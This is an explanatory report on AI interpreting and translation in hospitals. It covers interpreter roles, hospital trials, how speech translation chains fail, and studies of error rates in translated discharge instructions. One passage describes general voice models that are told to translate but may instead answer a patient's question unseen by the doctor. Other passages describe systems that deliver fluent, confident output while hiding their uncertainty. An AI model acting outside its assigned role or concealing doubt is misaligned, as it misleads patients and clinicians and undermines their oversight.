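# Human Oversight of AI Interpreting When Diagnoses and Deaths Are Communicated

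## What does a medical interpreter do, and what would AI take over?

Medical interpreters translate conversations between clinicians and patients who do not share a language. Until recently only people could do this work, but hospitals are now trying out software for part of it. For example, a doctor who speaks only English has to tell a patient who speaks only Spanish that a scan shows a cancer has spread. The hospital employs an interpreter who could come to the room, and it contracts with a company that can provide another by video. The patient's daughter, who grew up with both languages, is sitting by the bed. The doctor also has a tablet app that translates spoken English into spoken Spanish.

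All four options are forms of *interpreting*, which means carrying speech or signing from one language to another during a conversation. *Translation* is the same job for written text, such as the letter that confirms the result. People outside the field often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters in practice. Someone can check a translated letter before it is sent. Interpreting happens live and leaves no time for review or correction, as Haynes (2026) points out in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a report for the California Health Care Foundation.

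The employee and the person on the screen should both be *qualified interpreters*, who have proven skill in both languages, training in interpreting, and a duty of accuracy, impartiality and confidentiality. US law has its own definition. The person on the screen does *remote interpreting*, by video or telephone. The Prince Charles Hospital in Queensland is trying a round-the-clock video interpreting service in its emergency department, and all the service's interpreters hold national certification, according to Metro North Health's *On-demand video interpreter service reducing barriers to healthcare*. The daughter would be an *ad hoc interpreter*, an untrained stand-in. The app does *AI interpreting*, which means it turns the doctor's speech into text, translates the text and reads the translation aloud.

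Medical interpreting requires more than knowing two languages. Marshall's *Behind the Badge* profiles Sylvana Fernandez-Ellauri, who interprets at UVA, a teaching hospital in Virginia. She had learned English as a girl and worked as a paediatrician in Uruguay, but she still had to train and earn a certificate before interpreting for patients. "I was just a bilingual person," she told Marshall. Some hospitals also distinguish between bilingual staff and interpreters. At Austin Health in Melbourne, more than 200 employees signed up within two weeks for badges showing which languages they speak. Together they speak more than 65 languages, but staff must still book a certified interpreter for any clinical conversation.

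Relatives who interpret may answer for the patient, withhold distressing information or compromise the patient's privacy, as Nisar (2026) warns in *The critical role of interpreters in patient care*. In the scan case, the daughter would learn that her mother's cancer had spread a moment before having to tell her.

### Relaying, clarifying, mediating, advocating

A medical interpreter's job is mostly to relay what people say. Interpreters call this acting as a *conduit*, which means conveying everything, including the tone, without adding or leaving out anything. Fernandez-Ellauri opens each appointment by asking the doctor and the patient to talk to each other and not to her. She also warns them, "If you say something you don't want me to interpret, don't say it." She says that ten minutes later, both have forgotten and are looking at her again.

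Even a faithful translation can leave a patient confused. When a doctor prescribes a "water pill", meaning a diuretic, the literal Spanish for it means nothing to a Spanish speaker. Fernandez-Ellauri then interrupts, says that the interpreter would like to make sure the patient has understood, and asks the doctor for a definition rather than supplying one herself. CHIA (2018), California's association of healthcare interpreters, calls this role *message clarifier*. The interpreter watches for words that might mislead and helps the parties clarify them.

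An interpreter sometimes acts as a *cultural mediator*, helping when a clinician and patient take different things for granted. The *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), gives the example of a clinician who tells a patient to take a medicine by mouth while the patient is fasting for religious reasons. The interpreter may point out the conflict.

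A simulation at the Mayo Clinic is much closer to the scan result. Yeow, Partain and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Performance of Check In for Exchange of Clinical*, had 20 clinicians each tell a Spanish-speaking patient, played by an actor, that a cancer had progressed, and then raise the option of hospice care. Each clinician first met the interpreter, who warned them that *hospicio*, the Spanish word that looks like "hospice", means a home for destitute or homeless people, so a doctor who used it would seem to be offering a place in one. In ordinary practice, interpreters often have no chance to give that warning. Yeow and colleagues cite a survey in which just over 70% of interpreters said they never or seldom met the clinicians before a meeting about the goals of a patient's care.

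A current large language model can explain, if asked, why translating "hospice" as *hospicio* may mislead. Whether an interpreting app would raise the problem unprompted, before the doctor walks in, depends on how its makers designed it.

In rare cases, the interpreter may also act as an *advocate*. NCIHC's 2005 standards allow an interpreter to speak out to protect someone from serious harm. For instance, an interpreter who worked with the same patient last month might know of a drug allergy that today's doctor has missed. In *Interpreter Advocacy in Healthcare Encounters*, a 2021 paper for the council, Kontrimas, Langan and colleagues object to treating the four activities as separate roles. They see asking for a definition or explaining a custom as part of getting the message across. Advocacy differs in kind because the interpreter is arguing for a course of action rather than helping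 two people talk.

### How far beyond the words?

The profession has argued for at least 25 years over how broad an interpreter's role should be. NCIHC's *The Role Of The Health Care Interpreter* (2001) raised the question of whether a human interpreter should keep rigidly to one task, "much like a machine that performs a specific function", or take on others as the situation demands.

American and Australian codes of ethics differ on whether interpreters should act as advocates. The US council made advocacy one of nine ethical principles in its 2004 code, after a significant majority of the interpreters who responded to its consultation supported it. Kontrimas and colleagues concede that many in the profession still think interpreters should not advocate. The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT, 2012) bars its members from advocacy, guidance and advice while interpreting.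 They may not soften or strengthen a message, or give an opinion, even when asked for one. New Zealand's association adopted the same code.

The case for the strict view rests on the patient's right to speak. Kontrimas and colleagues defend advocacy but acknowledge that it goes wrong when interpreters take over the conversation, give medical advice or tell clinicians what to do, usually with good intentions. Patients and clinicians also press interpreters to take on other roles, and an interpreter who gives in to either is no longer impartial. The *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice* (2025) says that patients tend to treat the interpreter as a friend and advocate, while clinicians may expect the interpreter to take on separate tasks, such as obtaining the medical history. Fernandez-Ellauri describes patients who look to interpreters to save them, "like we're a rope".

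However, the interpreter is often the only person in the room who can follow both halves of the conversation, and so the only one who can notice when something goes wrong between the languages. Nisar, a physician and researcher in Queensland, studied clinicians and interpreters in Australian hearing clinics and found that many clinicians thought of the interpreter as a "vocal box" that swaps words. Nisar thinks this attitude harms both accuracy and trust. The study covered only audiology, but the same problem seems likely in oncology.

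The US council is rewriting its code and has collected comments on the draft, but has not yet issued the final version. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes interpreting as a "practice profession" like nursing or teaching, whose members judge each situation by its context and likely outcome instead of following fixed rules. But under NCIHC's *9. Advocacy*, interpreters may advocate only when they have objective and verifiable evidence of a serious, imminent and avoidable harm that nobody else has addressed. The harm may be emotional as well as physical, which matters when the conversation is about dying. One of the draft's examples shows how modest an intervention can be. A surgeon was severely rude, and the interpreter conveyed the rudeness along with the words, then asked the patient whether to say anything about it. The patient declined, caring more about the surgeon's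 skill than manners.

Even the strict code of AUSIT, the most conservative professional body, requires interpreters to do more than convert words, which narrows the dispute as it applies to AI. Interpreters must ask for repetition or an explanation when something is unclear, circumstances permitting, and must admit their mistakes and correct them promptly. If the conversation turns out to be beyond their competence, they must say so at once, and withdraw if there is no other remedy. Software that only converts words therefore falls short of this code. An app could do some of these things if its designers built them in. To replace the interpreter even on the strict view, it would have to do them reliably, and both correcting mistakes and reporting that a conversation is beyond its competence require it to detect when it has gone wrong.

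### Who needs an interpreter, and what hospitals are trying

Yeow and colleagues report that over 25 million people in the United States have *limited English proficiency*, the US legal term for speaking, reading or understanding English less than very well. Many recent papers, including theirs, prefer the term "non-English language preference". Haynes counts 6.4 million people with limited English proficiency in California, about one resident in six. For the UK, Word360 (2026) cites an NHS England figure of around one million people who speak English badly or not at all. This is a stricter test than the American one, so the two countries' figures are not directly comparable.

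Interpreters for these patients cost money and are difficult to find at short notice. Haynes gives typical US prices of $2 to $5 a minute for a telephone interpreter and $45 to $150 or more an hour for one on site. Vendors claim AI can cut the cost of language services by 50% to 70%, depending on the use and how much checking the buyer wants. The health organisations Haynes looked at were starting with low-risk material (appointment reminders, education leaflets and administrative calls). In Britain, Word360 launched an app for the health service in March 2026 that combines AI translation with libraries of clinically developed phrases. Nearly all the evidence on such tools concerns spoken rather than signed languages.

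Monash Health, a public health service in south-east Melbourne with 24,000 staff, has gone further and is trying AI interpreting in clinical conversations. In April 2026, *Co-designing an AI-supported interpreting & translation application*, by three of its staff (Jedwab, Plecic and Yap, 2026), described a team that was scoping and designing an application and aimed to assess its usability and accuracy in outpatient appointments. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that by June the health service had a commercial partner, the Australian company Heidi, and was using the tool with real patients. The tool initially covers 10 common languages, in consultations and on the wards. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

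According to Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*, 45% of its patients speak a language other than English at home. Many of them presumably speak English too, so the share who need an interpreter must be smaller. In the same announcement, Monash Health keeps professional interpreters for patients whose care is complex and for sensitive conversations. Giving a patient the scan result is a sensitive conversation, but the appointment looks like any other follow-up in a booking system, and the clerk who decides whether to book an interpreter may not know what the scan showed.

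### Three ways to override the machine

An *override* is a human displacing the machine, and it can come at three different times.

A hospital can assign a conversation to a human interpreter beforehand, as Monash Health says it will do with sensitive ones, so that the patient never depends on the software. But this requires someone to anticipate the conversation. A patient at a routine blood test may ask whether the treatment is still working, and a nurse using a tablet to interpret then has to talk about dying without warning.

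A human can also take over during the conversation. LanguageLine, one of the largest US interpreting companies, sells an automated interpreter that can pass the call to a person. Someone has to notice that a person is needed, but neither the doctor nor the patient can judge both the English and the Spanish, so they may both miss a mistake that sounds fluent. The seller also needs interpreters to take the call. Haynes notes that start-ups that began with AI lack the large interpreter networks of the older companies, so a hospital that buys from one of them may have to find interpreters elsewhere.

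Correction afterwards suits written text best, because translators can fix a draft before anyone relies on it, which is known as *post-editing*. Translators using software from Jaide Health, a start-up whose customers include Children's Hospital Los Angeles, review the machine's drafts and sort their edits into style, clarity and critical errors of meaning. Speech allows only a weaker version of this. Lexi, another start-up, keeps a transcript of every conversation, and clinicians and certified interpreters regularly audit the system's performance. An audit can improve the software, but if a patient has already gone home wrongly believing that the scan was clear, somebody still has to telephone them to correct the mistake.

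The human's role differs among these overrides. An interpreter who does the work hears the whole conversation, including the silences. A reviewer compares the machine's output with the original, either before or after the patient receives it. Someone on standby may hear nothing until called, then join a conversation about a spreading cancer halfway through, without a briefing or any knowledge of which words the machine has used. Vendors and hospitals describe all three as having a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must check, correct or be able to stop the output.

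## How does an AI interpreter work, and how does it fail?

The usual AI interpreter is a *cascade*, a chain of separate programs that each work on the output of the one before. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an app from UTHealth Houston that works in five steps. It records the voice, turns the speech into text, tidies the text using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary, translates it, and reads the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. This takes 9.7 seconds per message on average.

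### One sentence through the chain

Suppose the doctor with the scan result says, "We can't cure this cancer, but we can treat it."

The microphone picks up that sentence along with the daughter's voice, the television and an alarm in the corridor. OpenAI's developer guide *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate* recommends keeping each speaker on a separate audio track where possible, because overlapping speech is harder to handle when voices share a track. But a single bedside tablet usually records everyone together.

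Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, which current programs do well in good conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared 13 set-ups by their word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Ten of them scored between 3.9% and 9.5% on English spoken in quiet conditions. Scores varied more widely on whispered English, where Google's Gemini scored 5.0% and Zoom's recogniser 34.7%. Few doctors whisper when they give bad news, but many lower their voices, which may also make recognition less accurate.

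In many American accents the "t" at the end of "can't" is barely audible, so the recogniser may well transcribe "We can't cure this cancer, but we can treat it" as "We can cure this cancer, but we can treat it." A person would notice that the "but" no longer makes sense, but a recogniser is less likely to catch the error. It learns from recordings paired with transcripts, so it picks up less than a translation model does about how the parts of a sentence relate. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) suggests that this mismatch between sound and meaning is the main source of loss in the chain.

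The clean-up step removes "ums", adds punctuation and corrects likely mistakes. It could correct the sentence if the doctor had already called the cancer incurable. It could also change the out-of-place "but" to "and", removing the only clue to the error. The translator then correctly produces *Podemos curar este cáncer y podemos tratarlo*. Although only the first program made a serious mistake, a clear, pleasant voice tells the patient that the cancer is curable.

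This example is invented, but researchers have recorded similar failures. *VākQA* (2026) tested software that answers spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. The speech recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds similar, and the last program in the chain answered "heat" instead of "fungus". *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found that one wrong character can turn a Korean question into a different one.

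Small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the recogniser gets 98% of sentences right, the translator 97% and the synthetic voice 98%. The share of sentences that arrive intact is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93

so about seven sentences in a hundred go wrong somewhere. The chance of getting through a conversation of 20 sentences without any error is only about one in four.

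This calculation assumes that the microphone and the clean-up step are perfect, that errors occur independently, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Real errors cluster, because a noisy room spoils several sentences in a row, and some cancel out. In the Telugu tests, 11.9% of the answers were worse with machine transcripts than with perfect ones, and 4.8% were better. A translation model's score on clean text is also a poor guide to its reliability on transcribed speech. In *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a study of medical speech, one model's French-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale, fell from 50 to 30 when the model worked from machine transcripts.

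### Direct speech-to-speech models

A *direct* model replaces the chain with a single network that turns speech in one language into speech in another. OpenAI released one, GPT-Realtime-Translate, in May 2026. Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in June, and it now also runs in the Google Translate app. Both start translating before the speaker has finished. Waiting longer gives the model more context but leaves the listener further behind.

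Direct speech-to-speech translation is attractive because it doesn't rely on a transcript, which loses the doctor's tone and doesn't show which words were unclear. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the model preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.

*MultiMed-ST* found in April 2025 that most chains were clearly more accurate than direct models on medical speech, and attributed this partly to direct models needing thousands of hours of training data. That result is probably out of date. OpenAI has since trained its model on thousands of hours of professional interpreters' speech. Jung and Choi found that a model working directly from audio outperformed a comparable chain in noisy Korean, although they tested question answering rather than interpreting.

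A direct model offers less control than a chain. *DASHA* (2026), a study of doctor–patient conversations that mix Hindi and English, points out that later links in a chain cannot recover what earlier ones have lost, and that a direct model avoids this problem but gives up the separate parts. Engineers can inspect, replace or adjust each part of a chain. LingualAI lets clinicians add unusual medical terms to its vocabulary. OpenAI's translation model accepts no glossary or instructions, and OpenAI warns that it sometimes substitutes wrong names. A separate model transcribes the original speech, so a doctor who sees "can't" on the screen cannot be sure that the translation model picked it up.

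### Dedicated translation networks and large language models

Two main kinds of model do the translation step. A dedicated translation network learns from pairs of translated sentences and mostly works one sentence at a time, so it may fail to identify what a word like "it" refers to if the answer is three sentences back. A large language model learns from text of every kind and can take the whole conversation into account. Google has added its Gemini language model to Google Translate partly for this reason, and gives the example of the idiom "stealing my thunder", which makes little sense when translated word for word.

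A large language model can also do something other than translate. OpenAI says that its general voice models, when told to translate, may still answer a question or follow an instruction in the speech. If the patient asked, "Am I going to die?", such a model might reply to her, and the doctor would not know she had asked. OpenAI trained its dedicated translation model to avoid responding this way.

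Both kinds of system can invent content. At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Jue, a doctor, asked the hospital's translators to turn the output of Google Translate and ChatGPT back into English without seeing the original. Both programs had produced nonsense phrases and made-up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

### What the errors look like

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because nothing in the output marks the gap. Most of the difference between the best and worst speech recognisers on whispered speech came from missing words. OpenAI's translation model also tends to stay silent when someone is already speaking the listener's language. If a patient answers half in Spanish and half in English, the doctor may hear a translation of only the Spanish half, and will miss the English half if the app mutes the patient's voice.

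An AI interpreter may choose the wrong sense of a word, as when it translates "hospice" as *hospicio*. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from recordings of real clinics. A doctor wanted to check for autoimmune disease, "when like the body attacks itself", but the app translated this as tests for "self-prevention".

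Small words that determine a sentence's logic also get dropped. In the same study, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning", which turns a daily instruction into a condition. Feinberg and colleagues do not say whether the app or a human interpreter made these mistakes, and people make them too. Losing a hedge does similar damage, as when "The cancer may have spread" becomes "The cancer has spread".

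The remaining kinds of error can leave the facts intact. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, the International Medical Interpreters Association says that an interpreted message should draw the same response from the listener as the original. By that standard, formality matters. Spanish has a familiar *tú* and a polite *usted*, while English has only "you", so the program has to pick one when a young doctor speaks to an elderly woman. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* compared three programs on Portuguese discharge instructions, and reviewers rated Google Translate's version the least formal in three cases out of four.

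Intonation was LingualAI's main weakness. It paused in the wrong places in a question about nasal rinses. It also translated "That's expected. The swelling should go down over the next few weeks" correctly, but delivered it in a stiff, mechanical rhythm when it was meant to reassure. Direct models may do better, though Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) acknowledges that the translated voice can change after a long pause.

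Dialect and accent can cause problems at several steps. In Spain, *constipado* means having a cold, but in Mexico it can mean constipated. Google DeepMind reports that Live Translate can have difficulty identifying the language when speakers have non-native accents, switch quickly or use similar languages.

### Why nobody notices, and what an interpreter would do

Older translation software often produced broken sentences, so readers could see that something was wrong. Modern systems generate likely wording, so even their mistakes usually read as normal sentences. The synthetic voice then sounds just as confident when the wording is a guess. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review of recent research, concludes that fluency is an unreliable sign of safety and encourages people to rely on a system too much. Researchers often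 test recognition and translation separately, but Briva-Iglesias argues that they should test the whole chain, since components that work well separately can still produce a bad result together. The review also found much less research on spoken translation in healthcare than on written translation.

Clinicians may overestimate how well a machine-translated conversation went. Feinberg and colleagues cite research in which health professionals reported achieving their goals in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. This is weak evidence of overestimation, because a doctor can achieve the goal of a visit even when the conversation is slow and irritating. Still, the health professionals could report both results without anyone checking the translation.

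A human interpreter who doesn't hear "can't" clearly can ask the doctor to repeat it, say that it was unclear, or rephrase the point and check it. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, finds no systematic equivalent in current machine interpreting. When the input is unclear, systems typically output the most probable translation without flagging the doubt. Fantinuoli calls the result an "accuracy illusion", because systems score well on sentence tests but fail to keep a real conversation on track. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, likewise describe speech translation systems as accurate but rather static, though they think recent techniques could change this.

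Newer AI can do some of this, but mostly in voice assistants rather than translation products. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes a voice assistant, GPT-Realtime-2, that can tell the user it is having trouble instead of failing silently. In *InteractionBench* (2026), commercially hosted voice assistants flagged 23 out of 30 nonsensical questions, against 4 out of 30 for open models. OpenAI sells its translation model separately, and that model has no turn of its own to ask a question. Google's Live Translate outputs only translated speech and a transcript, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate*, and cannot call other software, such as a program that summons an interpreter. Training a model not to answer the patient's questions also seems to prevent it from asking for clarification.

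App makers can try to add the missing part around the model. LingualAI's designers intend it to monitor its own confidence and bring in a certified interpreter when confidence is low or the subject is serious, but their study used scripted recordings and did not test this. Researchers are also developing software that marks probable mistakes, as in *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026). Fantinuoli sketches an instruction telling a large language model to paraphrase cautiously, add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words when confidence drops below a threshold. In a hospital, such a hedge or omission would be another error unless the app told both people what was uncertain.

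### Why some languages fare worse

A *low-resource language* has little digital text for training, however many people speak it. The shortage can affect every step of interpreting, because the recogniser has fewer recordings to learn from, the translator has fewer translated sentences, and there may be no good synthetic voice. The made-up Somali words at Harborview are what one would expect from a system trained on too little Somali.

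The amount of training data only partly explains how well an AI translates a language. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, tested a November 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o on written instructions in six languages. Armenian and Somali did worst, as expected from their limited training data. But Bengali, which researchers have long classed as under-represented online, scored 3.6 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.5 for professional translators. Arabic and Chinese, which have far more text online, did worse than expected. Brewster and colleagues suggest that differences from English in grammar and sentence structure may partly explain these results.

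The Bengali result rests on 20 short texts and seven raters, and the human score used for comparison was only 3.5. Even so, it means that a hospital cannot predict quality from a language's reputation and has to test each language. A good result in writing also does not carry over to speech. OpenAI's translation model accepts more than 70 languages, including Bengali, but produces speech in only 13, and Bengali is not one of them. A doctor could therefore hear a Bengali-speaking patient in English, but the patient could not hear the doctor's answer in Bengali.

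## How often does machine translation of written medical instructions go wrong?

Translating written text should be easier for a machine than interpreting live conversation, because there is no speech to mishear. Researchers have tested it mostly on discharge instructions, which tell patients leaving hospital their diagnosis, their medicines and the reasons to come back. In these studies, the share of passages with a potentially harmful error ranges from almost none to more than nine in ten, and differences between languages account for much of that range.

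### The Seattle comparison

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful comparisons of a machine with professional translators. It used 34 sets of instructions, from 76 to 1,177 words long, that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and a machine each translated all 34 into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali.

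Martos and colleagues then cut the documents into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Two other professional translators per language scored the sections without knowing whether a person or the machine had translated them, and the same rater always scored both versions of a document. The blinding was probably imperfect, since clumsy phrasing can reveal a machine translation.

The translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation network, not a large language model. The hospital had tried both kinds on two sets of instructions per language. Its language staff preferred the network's output, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent things. The hospital also tried training the network on its own translated leaflets, 1,917 of them in Spanish, but this helped only in Vietnamese, and Microsoft did not offer the option for Somali. The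 results come from one product of an older type, so they are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

The raters scored each section from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (accuracy and completeness), meaning, and severity of errors. Errors with a severity score of 3 or lower counted as "clinically impactful", meaning they could harm the patient or impair or delay care. In one published example, a list of what to expect after surgery had "Changes in poetry" instead of "Changes in sensation". In another, parents were told to check that the "test tube" was in the right place before each feed, when the original meant a tube running through the nose to the stomach. A third translation left out the line about taking rescue medicines when a child feels unwell, which a parent may be less likely to notice than a wrong word like "poetry". Martos and colleagues do not say whether a machine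 or a person made these errors.

In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each made clinically impactful errors in 7% of sections. The machine made such errors in far more sections than the professionals did in the other three languages: 41% against 14% in Vietnamese, 52% against 20% in Chinese, and 92% against 13% in Somali.

### What "no worse" means

Martos and colleagues describe the Spanish output as largely *non-inferior* to professional translation. In a non-inferiority test, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be before it matters, a limit called the margin. They then estimate the difference between the two methods, and the new method passes only if the whole confidence interval around that estimate falls short of the margin. A study that only finds no significant difference has not shown that the methods are equally good, because a small study can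 easily miss a real difference.

In the Seattle study, machine translation passed if the interval for how far it trailed professional translators stayed below 0.2 points on the five-point scale. In Spanish, it passed on adequacy and on severity of errors, where it trailed by 0.03 points (interval −0.09 to 0.14). It failed on meaning, where it trailed by 0.08 points but the interval reached 0.20. It was clearly worse on fluency, trailing by 0.38 points.

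Martos and colleagues call the Spanish machine translations inferior in meaning because they treat any interval that touches the margin as evidence of inferiority. But the interval runs from −0.04, slightly better than the professionals, to 0.20, right at the margin, so the result is inconclusive. In the other languages, machine translation was clearly worse than professional translation. In Somali, it scored about two points worse on severity.

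A margin on an average score can also miss rare but serious errors, because they barely change the average. If a machine matched the professionals in 95 sections out of 100 but scored 1 in the other five, where they scored 5, its average would be only 0.2 points lower. The share of sections with a serious error is more useful to a patient.

### From sections to whole documents

Even that share understates the risk, because a family takes home a whole document. The Seattle documents had 148 ÷ 34 ≈ 4.35 sections on average. If 7% of sections contain a clinically impactful error and the errors fall at random, the share of documents with at least one is

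1 − 0.93^4.35 ≈ 0.27

or about 27%. Martos and colleagues counted 23.5% for the machine in Spanish. The table repeats the calculation for each language.

| Language and translator | Sections with an impactful error | Documents with one, if errors fell at random | Documents with one, as counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, machine | 7% | 27% | 24% |
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 27% | 12% |
| Vietnamese, machine | 41% | 90% | 82% |
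| Vietnamese, professional | 14% | 48% | 38% |
| Chinese, machine | 52% | 96% | 88% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 62% | 59% |
| Somali, machine | 92% | almost 100% | 97% |
| Somali, professional | 13% | 45% | 32% |

Every count is lower than predicted, partly because errors cluster. A translator who gets "feeding tube" wrong once will probably get it wrong each time the phrase comes up, so the errors are concentrated in fewer documents.

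Unequal length has the same effect. If 41% of sections contain an error, as in the Vietnamese machine translations, two documents of five sections each have a 93% chance of containing at least one error. If one document instead has a single section and the other has nine, their chances are 41% and 99%. The average falls to 70%, although the error rate and the total number of sections have not changed.

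Clustering also complicates the Spanish result. The professionals' ten faulty sections were in four documents, while the machine's ten were in eight, so twice as many families would have gone home with a faulty document from the machine. Martos and colleagues report no significant difference here, but 34 documents are too few to rule out a real doubling.

The professionals also did surprisingly badly. Raters found an error that could at least delay care in 59% of the professionally translated Chinese documents. Either the hospital's translation vendor was careless in Chinese or the Chinese raters were strict, and the study cannot show which. Comparing machine and professional translations within a language is safe because the same people judged both, but comparing results for Chinese with those for Somali is less safe.

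### What studies of language models found

Studies of large language models have mostly reported much lower rates of harm. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both programs translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese. Accuracy was lower in Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate, according to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI in medical interpreting. At most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

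These figures are consistent only if most of the mistakes were harmless. Emergency instructions in an earlier study averaged about six and a half sentences. At that length, 90% accuracy per sentence would leave at least one mistake in about half of all documents (1 − 0.9^6.5 ≈ 0.50).

The best result so far is for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to translate 100 instructions that emergency clinicians in Boston had typed for real patients. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified medical interpreters reviewed the translations. The average score for severity of errors was 5.0 out of 5, where higher is better. Only one translation scored low enough to need a second look, because a reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion".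 The team judged the phrase acceptable because it is one of several Spanish terms for the injury.

Carreras Tartak and colleagues found no unacceptable translations in a sample of 100, which rules out rates much above 3% but not lower ones. If the true rate were 3%, about one in twenty samples of that size would still contain no unacceptable translations. The team had also refined its instructions to the model on earlier batches of discharge notes from the same department, so a hospital that simply pastes its text into a chatbot may get worse translations.

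Wu and colleagues at UMass Chan Medical School studied harder languages on a much smaller scale. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, they used the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four short texts into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional translator per language judged the output. The translators considered none of ChatGPT-4's 12 translations dangerous, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of dangerous translations as high as 22%. Copilot and Google Translate both produced potentially harmful text in Albanian and Portuguese, though the paper's counts for these two programs are slightly inconsistent.

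### Why the results differ so much

Some of the improvement from the older network to language models is probably real, but the studies also differ in other ways that affect the results, so they don't show that language models have solved the problem.

Differences in how studies define harm may matter most. The Seattle study and Wu's both tested Vietnamese, and both scored fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity out of 5. The Seattle machine translations averaged about 3.5 across the four measures, and raters found clinically impactful errors in 41% of sections. Wu's three programs averaged only slightly higher, between 3.6 and 3.7, yet the translator found no harmful text. Wu's team asked separately whether a passage put the patient in danger, whereas the Seattle team counted any error that might delay care. Wu's Albanian translator noted that ChatGPT-4 had mistranslated the diagnosis in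 two of the four texts and had left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", but rated none of these errors as dangerous, though some might well have counted in Seattle.

Raters also vary in strictness, which readers can judge only if the raters score human translations too. The Seattle raters found fault with 7% to 20% of the sections translated by professionals, which shows roughly how strict they were. Carreras Tartak and colleagues included no human translations, so readers can't tell whether their reviewers would also have given a professional 5.0 or were just generous.

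Error rates also vary a good deal by language. The Boston study tested only Spanish, in which even the older network did about as well as professionals on serious errors. A near-perfect score in Spanish is therefore weak evidence about Somali, one of the two languages in which Brewster and colleagues found ChatGPT-4o weakest. HealthDay's *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (2024) reports on a comparison in which ChatGPT made clinically significant errors in 33.3% of its Haitian Creole translations, Google in 23.3% and professionals in 8.3%.

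About four in five of the Seattle documents came from templates, which someone had presumably proofread, while the Boston documents were free text, including any typing errors the clinicians had left in. A machine may translate such errors as written. In one older test, a doctor typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and the patient's Spanish version described a patch on the back.

None of these studies set out to test translations of bad news. Only one of the 34 Seattle documents came from the cancer and blood disorders service, and emergency instructions mostly cover what to take and when to return. A letter confirming that a cancer has spread contains fewer doses and more hedged statements, and its tone matters more. The closest evidence is on scan reports. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists check 310 German reports that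 the translation program DeepL had translated into English, and concluded that such translations still need expert review.

### How much the machines have improved

Early studies of Google Translate are now useful mainly for showing how much the technology has improved. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 100 emergency instructions containing 647 sentences. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors that could cause significant harm appeared in 2.3% of the Spanish sentences and 7.7% of the Chinese ones. By the same arithmetic as before, up to about 14% of Spanish documents and 41% of Chinese ones would contain such an error.

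The worst error was a mistranslation of "hold." "Hold the kidney medicine" means stop taking it, but the Chinese version told patients to keep taking it until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. The Spanish version had the same error. Khoong and colleagues classed both as potentially life-threatening.

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 common instructions in more languages. Volunteers from outside health care explained in English what each translation meant. The translations kept the meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian, where "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile" in an instruction about pain relief. Only two volunteers assessed the Armenian translations. The Spanish and Chinese results were nearly the same as those from the professional translators in 2019, which suggests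 that lay readers can judge basic accuracy about as well as professionals.

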